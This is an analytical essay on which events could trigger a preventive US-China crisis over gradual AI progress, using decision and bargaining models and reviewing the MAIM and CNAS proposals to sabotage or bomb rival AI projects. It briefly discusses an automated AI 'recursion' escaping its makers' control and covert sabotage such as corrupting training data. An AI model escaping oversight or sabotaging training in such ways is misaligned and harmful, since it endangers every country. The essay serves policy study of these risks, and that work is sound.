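# Events That Could Trigger a Crisis During Gradual AI Progress

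## Why gradual AI progress raises the question of a trigger

In the study of international crises, a trigger is a discrete event that leads leaders to consider or make a decision they had been putting off. An assassination, a border clash or a weapons test can have this effect. It is an open question whether something similar could happen in the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly between the United States and China. A state that expects AI to make a rival far stronger has a reason to act early, while it still can. But AI improves in small steps, and no single step makes acting today clearly better than acting next month, so a government could accept the case for early action and still keep waiting.

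In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that states have in the past resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive gain in power. They doubt that AI would lead to such a war, because officials without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss very advanced AI as science fiction, and because it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that sustains itself because AI systems do AI research. The risk of war therefore depends partly on whether a particular event makes the explosion evident.

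### Definitions

Writers broadly agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, but their exact definitions differ. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets the bar at human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues set it at the level of the most competent humans, and RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* counts only economically useful cognitive work. Other definitions are financial or economic. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10%. A system could meet one definition and fail the others, and there is no agreed test. Third Way's *What Is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* notes that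 the economist Tyler Cowen already counted o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, as AGI; few governments acted as though he was right.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people fear it would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. Experts dispute whether any AI could do that. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the research organisation RAND, contains several views. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI could not give a state high confidence in disarming a rival with well-protected nuclear forces, so the state's power to coerce the United States or China would stay limited. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what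 leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. If Mueller is right, Fearon's argument can make states safer only if the leaders concerned accept it.

Preventive action is sabotage, cyberattack, military strike or ultimatum meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Pre-emptive action is a strike meant to stop an attack that the striker believes is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to use. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. An attack on a rival's AGI project would nearly always be preventive, because training a model is not an imminent attack.

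Two more terms concern how states decide when to act. A red line is a stated limit with a threatened response for crossing it. According to Mueller, a precise red line makes the threat more credible but also lets an opponent safely come right up to the line. A focal point is an option or moment that separate actors choose because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed the idea, asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Noon had no advantage over other times except that each person could expect the other to think of it.

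### What continuous progress looks like

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Thirteen models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, held the record on release, according to data from 1 September 2026. After December 2024 no new record exceeded the old one by much more than three points, while Epoch's 90% confidence interval around a recent leader's score is about six points wide. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 162.5 points against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap too small for an outsider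 to be sure from the index alone that it was the better model.

The lead also changes hands quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, drawing on Epoch's data, reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. A head of government who treated each new best model as an alarm would have had one every couple of months and would soon have started ignoring them.

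Most of these changes in the lead matter little from China's perspective, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American company. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the index, a level an American model had passed in March. The gap between the countries widens and narrows, but these figures show no single day when the United States pulled away.

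Analysts can disagree about when even a marked change of pace began. One Epoch AI analysis found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The newer analysis, which fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, gives rates of 6 and 14 points and ties the break to September 2024. Some disagreement is expected because the two studies treat older models differently. But the technology was public and the acceleration was large, and analysts at one organisation, looking back over the same index, still dated it five months apart. An intelligence service would have found it harder to recognise such a break as it happened.

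Such an index covers only models that companies have released or let others test, so it would miss a more capable system inside a laboratory. Steady progress on the index also doesn't rule out a sudden jump in a capability that matters militarily. A model might gain two points and become able, for the first time, to break into a system that had resisted every earlier model. Rendall and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that an intelligence explosion could produce superintelligence very quickly. Gradual progress describes the recent past well, but it may not describe the future.

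### No agreed moment of arrival

CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Policymakers would face different choices in each. But CNAS's August 2026 report warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence proves "neither discrete nor observable". Those are separate problems. If AGI arrived abruptly but in secret, the rival would not know when it had happened. If it arrived slowly and in full view, everyone would have the same evidence but would not agree that anyone had crossed a threshold. CNAS nonetheless advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Deciding when to intervene would be much harder if the phases blurred together.

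Gradual progress can still be dangerous. In her essay in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". During this period, states know little about one another's capabilities, intentions and thresholds, and they have no equivalent of missiles to count. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends developing AI faster, and openly enough for rivals to follow the progress. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

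The contributors expect advanced AI in different decades, so governments that relied on their forecasts would probably watch for it at different times. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps expects it in 15 to 30 years.

### Two events with dates: 1949 and 1957

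AI development has no step like the first Soviet atomic test, which had a clear outcome and put debris into the air that foreign aircraft could collect. The Soviet programme was also gradual, with years of mining uranium, building reactors and extracting plutonium, most of it out of sight. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949, at a site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government kept quiet about the test. On 3 September an American weather plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris, and on 23 September President Truman told the public.

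The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Six weeks earlier, it had successfully flown the same type of rocket as a missile and then announced that it had an intercontinental weapon. The missile flight was, if anything, more direct evidence of military power, but many in the West doubted the claim, and it caused far less alarm than the satellite. People didn't have to rely on Moscow's word about Sputnik, because amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal on their own equipment.

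Both events changed American policy. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and within a year of Sputnik the United States had a civilian space agency, NASA, and a federal programme to fund science education. Neither event led to a preventive attack. Some Americans argued for one after 1949, but NSC-68, the government's strategy paper of April 1950, considered and rejected the option. Two cases cannot establish much, but they are a reason not to assume that a clear and alarming event leads to violence, since it may force a decision without determining what that decision will be.

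### Five tests for a trigger

The contrast suggests five questions to ask of any event that might serve as a trigger in the competition over AI.

1. Is it visible to outsiders? Secret Soviet reactors were poor candidates. Radioactive debris and a radio signal from orbit were good ones.
2. Is it sharply dated? Leaders can put off a response to a trend indefinitely. A dated event gives everyone a before and an after.
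3. Can outsiders attribute it? In 1949 only one country could have been responsible, and in 1957 that country was boasting. Other kinds of event, sabotage and computer intrusion among them, may leave the responsible party in doubt for months.
4. Is it evidence of future power? A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can carry a warhead to another continent. A new record on an AI benchmark supports a much weaker inference, partly because, as CNAS points out, a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence.
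5. Does it leave time and means to act? A sign that comes after the rival has secured its advantage is useless for prevention, and so is an early sign to a state with no workable way of stopping the project.

The last two questions involve a tradeoff. More conclusive evidence that a rival is about to become dominant is likely to come later and leave less time to respond. Early evidence leaves plenty of time, but a cautious leader can reasonably say that it proves nothing yet. The Soviet test was a partial exception because it proved that the Soviet Union had the technology at a time when the United States still had far more bombs. It is not obvious that any event in AI development would combine conclusive evidence with time to respond so well.

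An event can also score well without being a trigger. Mueller points out that China's leaders might have no interest in preventive action. They might let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use, and concentrate on stealing the results. Even the most visible and precisely dated American breakthrough would then be a reason for them to increase espionage.

### Attention, justification and coordination

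An event can move leaders in three ways, which do not always occur together. First, it can bring a matter that specialists have followed for years to the attention of the head of government. Sputnik drew extraordinary attention, although informed officials already knew that both superpowers planned to launch satellites.

A trigger can also justify action by giving a leader a reason that they find sufficient or can defend to others. The law restricts preventive strikes against distant dangers more than pre-emptive strikes against immediate ones, so a leader who wants to strike has an incentive to find an event that makes a distant danger look immediate. An event that only attracts attention does not provide such a reason. For example, a major product launch might dominate the news for a week without giving any government grounds to act. An intelligence report that never reaches the press might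 still convince a president, even if only a dozen people read it.

That intelligence report would do little, however, for the third effect, coordination. Preventive action usually requires several actors to move together, such as ministries, armed services, legislators and allies, and each may hesitate to go first. Common knowledge of an event helps them coordinate, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. A public, dated event can then become a focal point, even if it adds little to what the best-informed officials had already concluded privately. The action they take together need not be an attack. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed to install a direct communications link, which they could have done years earlier.

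## How a single event can change a decision to strike

An event can change a government's decision only if the government was already close to acting or the event changes its estimates a lot. A small model shows how much the estimates would have to change. Its numbers are invented, but the model shows which assumptions matter most.

### A threshold for striking

Suppose a government is considering a strike on a rival's AI project. It has to estimate four quantities:

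- p, the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if left alone
- s, the share of that danger a strike would remove
- L, the loss if the rival succeeds
- C, the cost of striking, including retaliation

On average, the government gains by striking if p × s × L > C. Suppose L is 100 and C is 20, measured in the same unit, and a strike removes half the danger, so s is 0.5. The government should then strike if p is above 20/50, or 0.4.

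The threshold for p depends heavily on s. If a strike would remove only a quarter of the danger, p has to exceed 0.8. If it would remove less than a fifth, even a government certain of the danger should hold back. An event can therefore change the decision without changing p. If the government learns that the rival has copied its model to a dozen hidden sites, s falls. A war that has already begun over something else may lower C, because the government is already bearing part of it. If C falls to 10, the threshold falls to 0.2.

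### One loud signal or ten quiet ones

Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise a probability on new evidence. The government converts its probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. A prior probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an event has a 0.8 chance of happening if the danger is real and a 0.1 chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 9, and this single event raises p to 8/17, or about 0.47, which is above the government's threshold.

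Ten minor signs, such as a large order for chips or a group of researchers who stop publishing, can also raise p to 0.47. If each sign is only 1.23 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the ten ratios multiply to about 7.9. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. Ten reports that all come from the same engineer are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | p afterwards (prior 0.10) | Above 0.40? |
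|---|---|---|---|
| One weak signal | 1.23 | 0.12 | No |
| Nine weak signals | 6.4 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Ten weak signals | 7.9 | 0.47 | Yes |
| One event, false-alarm rate 0.1 | 8 | 0.47 | Yes |
| The same event, false-alarm rate 0.4 | 2 | 0.18 | No |

The last row shows what happens if someone can fake the event, by bluff or forgery. If fakes raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.4 (the chance of seeing the event when there is no real danger), the event lifts p only to 0.18. Much less faking would stop the event from triggering a strike, since with these numbers it no longer raises p above 0.4 once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 0.13.

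### What an event adds to the evidence

A perfect reasoner would have decided to strike after the ninth weak signal, without any dramatic event. If real governments respond more to a dramatic event than to small signs that together provide equally strong evidence, something other than the evidence must explain the difference.

Part of a single event's effect probably comes from the attention it draws. The first weak signal moves p from 0.10 to 0.12, and a busy official could reasonably treat that as no change. An official who dismisses ten such signals still puts p at 0.10 when the evidence supports 0.47. If a dramatic event then makes someone reread the whole file, the event and the ten neglected signals together raise p to 0.88. The government would appear to overreact to one event, though much of its reaction would be to evidence it had held for months.

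An event can also create a political opening without providing evidence about the danger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that German leaders were willing to run serious risks of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared the further growth of Russian military power. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo gave Austria-Hungary a quarrel with Serbia that Germany could back, though it provided no evidence about Russia's growth. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but he thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

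The simple inequality compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually wait, so deadlines also affect its decision. At p = 0.47, striking now brings an average gain of 3.5 (0.47 × 50, minus 20). Suppose the government will know for certain in three months whether the danger is real. If it waits, it will strike only if the danger is real, for an average gain of about 14 (0.47 × 30). So it should wait, even though p is above the threshold, unless the delay would cut s from 0.5 to below about 0.28. News that the rival will soon move its computers underground could therefore trigger an attack even if the government's estimate of p had not changed in weeks.

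### Acting only if the other does

To model coordination, suppose a strike requires both a president and an allied government whose air bases the aircraft must use. Each gains 10 if both act, loses 20 if it acts alone, and gets 0 if it doesn't act. Each should act only if it thinks the chance that the other will act is above two-thirds. Both acting and neither acting are stable outcomes, because in either case neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

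Suppose the president and the ally each receive the same convincing secret report, and neither knows whether the other has it. The president thinks there is an even chance that the ally has seen it. An ally who has not seen it will not act, so the president holds back. The ally reasons the same way, so neither acts even though both believe in the danger. A public event that revealed the same information would be common knowledge and could serve as a focal point, though both could still hold back.

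Some scholars have described pre-emptive war as a similar game between enemies, in which neither side wants to attack alone but each would attack if it expected the other to. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve such a problem by talking. His objection also applies to two allies with a secure telephone line. It is weaker when a leader needs the support of a legislature, a coalition of a dozen governments or the general public, because no leader can share secret intelligence with all of them. A public event should therefore matter most when many people have to agree, and rather little when a president can act alone.

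Common knowledge can also support restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects risk. They conclude that the incentives will favour speed until countries develop ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. A public accident could provide some of that knowledge. In their model, though, cooperation becomes more stable only when the countries think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting it first.

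### Why the rival cannot simply buy peace

The analysis so far has treated the rival as a passive target, but it could offer concessions to avoid an attack. Since war destroys things that both sides value, there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon explains preventive war as a failure of commitment. The rising state can promise to be modest, but it will have reason to demand more once it is stronger, and no authority can enforce that promise. The declining state may go to war to avoid the peacetime terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other, so better information alone would not solve the problem.

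Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such a breakdown. Two states divide a benefit in every period, and either can instead fight a war that destroys part of the benefit permanently and gives the winner the rest. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state could secure, B is the total value of what they can divide from now on, and δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states together would lose by fighting.

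Suppose the benefit is worth 1 a year and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, so B is 10. War destroys a fifth of this, leaving 8. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 2.4 to it and 5.6 to the declining state, and the surplus is 2. If the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 70% next year and stay there, fighting will then be worth 5.6 to it, or 5.04 in today's terms. This rise of 2.64 exceeds the surplus, so the declining state attacks. Peace would give the declining state at most the whole benefit this year and 4.4 from next year onwards, together worth 4.96 today, which is less than the 5.6 it can get by fighting.

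If the same shift takes four years, at ten percentage points a year, the rise in the first year is only 0.48. The rising state can let the declining state keep the whole benefit until the shift is complete. Peace is then worth about 6.3 to the declining state, and the two can reach a deal.

A slower shift does not always prevent fighting. If each year counts for 99% of the one before, fighting at once is worth 56 to the declining state and peace is worth about 46, even with the shift spread over four years. For a government that cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present, a few years of good terms do not make up for a permanently worse position. The states fight even though Powell's condition, which compares one period with the next, does not hold at any single step of this slow rise. Gradual AI progress is therefore most reassuring when leaders care mainly about the next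 few years. Many do, but a regime that fears for its survival may take a longer view.

Powell shows that, for very patient states, a single jump in the rising state's chance of winning leads to war if it exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. If d is a fifth, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. Powell also corrects Fearon's earlier result that a jump of any size could cause war when states bargained over strategic territory such as a mountain pass. That result depended on treating the losses from war as negligible for patient states. On this reasoning, a visible jump in AI capability would make bargaining fail only if it changed the balance of power by a large amount, or led the rival to believe that it soon would.

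Jack Levy, a political scientist, suggests that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive action when they cross an important military threshold. His clearest example is the nuclear threshold, for which he cites the Osirak raid and Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian facility. Without an agreed threshold for AGI, leaders would have to judge whether a particular event was comparable to crossing the nuclear threshold.

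### Striking on uncertain intelligence

In the bargaining example, both states know exactly how power will shift. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a state may be able to hide. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the state can invest in secret, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence. David Lake, in a reply on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, stresses that in their model a military investment takes time to produce power, and the other state can attack during the delay. An AI project would presumably involve such a delay too, though no one knows how long.

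Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how the decision to strike changes over time. One state pursues nuclear weapons while another monitors its progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until it thinks the weapons are imminent, and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the other state finds out, so the model's outcomes include unexpected acquisition of the bomb, crises over suspected progress and possibly wars fought by mistake. In the model, once the programme has succeeded, the two states bargain and no war follows. This comes close to a theory of triggers, because the date of a crisis depends on when someone discovers progress as well as on when the progress happens. The theory also depends on the watching state being able to recognise when success is imminent, which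 is harder with AGI than with enriched uranium.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state that is suspected of building a bomb and can allow full inspection or refuse it. Its opponent then decides whether to attack. In the model, the less accurate the opponent's intelligence is, the more inclined it is to attack. With some probability, the state builds no bomb but refuses inspection, and the opponent attacks even though its intelligence correctly indicates that there is no bomb.

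Suppose the opponent begins at p = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, an all-clear from a source that is right 90% of the time lowers p to 0.14, while one from a source that is right 60% of the time lowers it only to 0.5, still above the threshold of 0.4. A state may also refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to a bomb, since inspection can harm it in ways its opponent cannot see. An AI company might have the same problem if it could prove that it had no dangerous model only by opening its servers to a foreign government.

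These results seem to conflict with *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which argues that uncertainty could help prevent a war over AI. A rival of the United States may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each claim a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%. An event that raised just the second probability to 90% would raise the combined chance to about 44%, enough to cross the threshold.

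The disagreement is largely about a government's initial estimate of the threat, because ambiguous evidence doesn't raise a low estimate or lower a high one. Most governments today appear to have a low estimate of the threat from AGI, so ambiguity probably favours inaction for now. A frightening event could reverse this even if it did not lead to a strike itself, because it would make the government more suspicious of later ambiguous signs.

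### What the models leave out

The threshold model depends on numbers that no one can measure. After the event with a likelihood ratio of 8, an adviser with a prior of 0.1 would recommend a strike, but one with a prior of 0.05 would advise against it because p would rise to only 0.30. The payoffs are just as uncertain. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, and finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment can create conditions for cooperation. Such games are better for working out what an assumption implies than for estimating the likelihood of war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that likelihood to be low in absolute terms.

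Most of the models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. In one variant, Powell relaxes this assumption, and a ruling faction may choose war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the state as a whole would do better with a settlement. A leader in that position might welcome a trigger even if it revealed almost nothing about the rival.

Leaders also may not revise their beliefs as the models require. Rational leaders who meet unexpected firmness from an opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought and that they are less likely to win. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. If that is generally true, an AI demonstration might convince a rival that the United States was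 determined without convincing it that the technology worked.

Even a correct model might not identify the event that matters. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

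## Proposals to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project

Two published proposals would have governments prepare, while AI is still improving gradually, to disable a rival's AI project by force. One, from March 2025, applies to any state that fears a rival's superintelligence. The other, from August 2026, concerns what the United States might do to stop China from developing AGI. Both depend on leaders recognising when to act, but they differ on which events would signal this.

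### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data.

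They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else. Some, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's infrastructure, would let it subdue rivals without attacking their nuclear forces. Others might defeat those forces, for example by locating hidden submarines. Rivals could find a failed project just as alarming, because an AI system that escaped its makers' control would endanger every country.

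Hendrycks and colleagues also think that sabotage is fairly easy. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage: agents read a developer's internal messages or break into its employees' phones.
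2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers corrupt training data, make chips fail more often or degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. Theft of model weights also belongs on this rung.
3. Overt cyberattack: hackers delete code, or disable cooling systems and power plants.
4. Physical attack: missiles or bombs hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. Broader hostilities: the attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

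They consider the fourth rung of the escalation ladder "likely unnecessary". They want each side to explain its ladder to the other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also advise building large data centres far from cities.

Sabotaging or bombing a rival's AI project would mean attacking before the rival had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such attacks with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call the attacks pre-emptive, though most would be preventive under the usual legal distinction. They would probably disagree, because they argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. If other governments agreed, evidence of such a bid would give a national leader a legal justification as well as a reason to attack.

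Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They imagine an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and has them develop the next generation. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state that ran a recursion as fast as possible would very probably lose control of it, so other countries would have reason for alarm even if they trusted that state's intentions.

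A recursion would be strong evidence of future power, but outsiders might not see it start. A data centre full of automated researchers may look much like one that answers customers' questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that states might sabotage the wrong kind. They want states to use the threat of attack to obtain inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect facilities on site and report whether a dangerous model was being built there, without revealing the owner's secrets.

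They also describe two developments that outsiders could see much earlier. One is a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily observe, and expect China to move against it before the project was finished. The other is an attempt to shield data centres from attack. Even rumours of this could persuade a rival that a bid for dominance had begun, so they recommend an understanding that neither side will do it. Construction takes years and has a visible beginning, so it is easier to date than a recursion, but it reveals more about what a state intends than about what its AI can do.

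### The CNAS plan for stopping Chinese AGI

In the August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, argues that a state could turn AGI into power only if the system performed valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. He also thinks that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding goal, as Silicon Valley does, and might never do so. Both judgements weaken the case for an early strike, because the US government might find no distinct Chinese AGI project to attack, and might still have time to respond if such a project succeeded.

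Press coverage of the report concentrated on bombing, which the report's summary doesn't mention. The summary lists rehearsing an intervention alongside diplomatic channels to China and a better way of tracking the inputs to AGI. In the body of the report, Stokes writes that if China made a "surprise technological breakthrough" and had AGI or was close to it, the US government should consider extreme measures. These include strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, possibly before China had finished developing it. He adds that officials would have to decide which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He wants the government to study whether strikes are feasible, but he doesn't advise it to carry them out.

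The four phases in the CNAS report help show when the United States would have to decide whether to strike. While both countries are still pursuing AGI, there is no specific event to respond to. The decision becomes urgent if China is about to achieve AGI. If China gets AGI first, a strike might come too late, and Stokes advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology in that case. He thinks China's alleged thefts of American technology would justify this, though he notes that American intelligence has not been organised for such work for decades.

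The plan therefore depends on recognising the cusp. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which in effect asks them to specify a trigger in advance. He compared the task to how an earlier generation learned about nuclear weapons and worked from the science to the policy. The task is hard because AGI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for an inspector to measure. CNAS recommends tracking "key performance thresholds" for advanced models, but someone would still have to decide which threshold justified an attack.

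William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them. He objects to attacking a nuclear-armed state over something it has not yet done, so his objection would apply even if the intelligence were excellent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject AGI as the threshold for a different reason. They accept that "AGI" is so vague that a rival threatened with sabotage for reaching it would not know clearly what to avoid. A recursion is at least something a developer chooses to do. MAIM's defenders and critics disagree mainly about whether a recursion has a recognisable beginning.

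### The dispute over red lines

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had called in 2023 for states to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international moratorium, so the team has no objection in principle to threatening AI projects. The paper sets out seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must be both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and that side must respond to incentives. MIRI sees the lack of a clear red line that can be monitored as MAIM's major problem.

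A state can make deterrence difficult by approaching a recursion in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to increase smoothly, and a model built to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested that threshold by bringing down the American power grid.

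Their reply shows that a vague threat can deter, but the analogy is imperfect because a recursion could be harder to detect than an attack on the grid. If hackers shut down the grid, everyone would know that it had happened and when, and the only uncertainty would be whether the damage was bad enough to justify the response. With a recursion, a government might not know whether anything had happened. A vague red line can still make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help the threatening state decide when to act.

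The second problem, which MIRI points out, is that a recursion is about as late a warning as a state could choose, and might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even months might not be enough. Suppose a recursion speeds up research tenfold and a rival needs three months to notice it, confirm it and decide what to do. In that time the leader would make 30 months of progress at the old rate, while the rival would make three. A seven-month lead would grow to almost three years before the rival began its attack.

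As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion proves too late a red line, inspections could help states enforce earlier ones with wider safety margins. MIRI had already identified a circularity here. Under MAIM, states obtain inspections by threatening to attack a rival that crosses a red line, but they can't tell whether it has crossed the line without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would be a much more aggressive policy. Hendrycks and Khoja say pressure could bring reluctant states to accept inspections, but they don't explain how the pressure would begin without a violation that others could see.

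In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge progress from computing power, chips and data centres, because new algorithms can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts and surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that progress may come in spurts and that rivals would need to watch many separate laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying can also cause trouble, because an agent sent to check on a rival's model is well placed to steal it.

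Arnold fears that the United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design that really did put China ahead. Each side knows that the other could make such mistakes, so each may be tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't address Arnold's more specific point that a state can't follow a policy of attacking at the right moment unless it can recognise that moment.

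MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But these activities are much weaker evidence of a bid for dominance, because most large data centres are not part of one. MIRI accepts this because it wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether. A government that wants the benefits of advanced AI is unlikely to set its red line that early.

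### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

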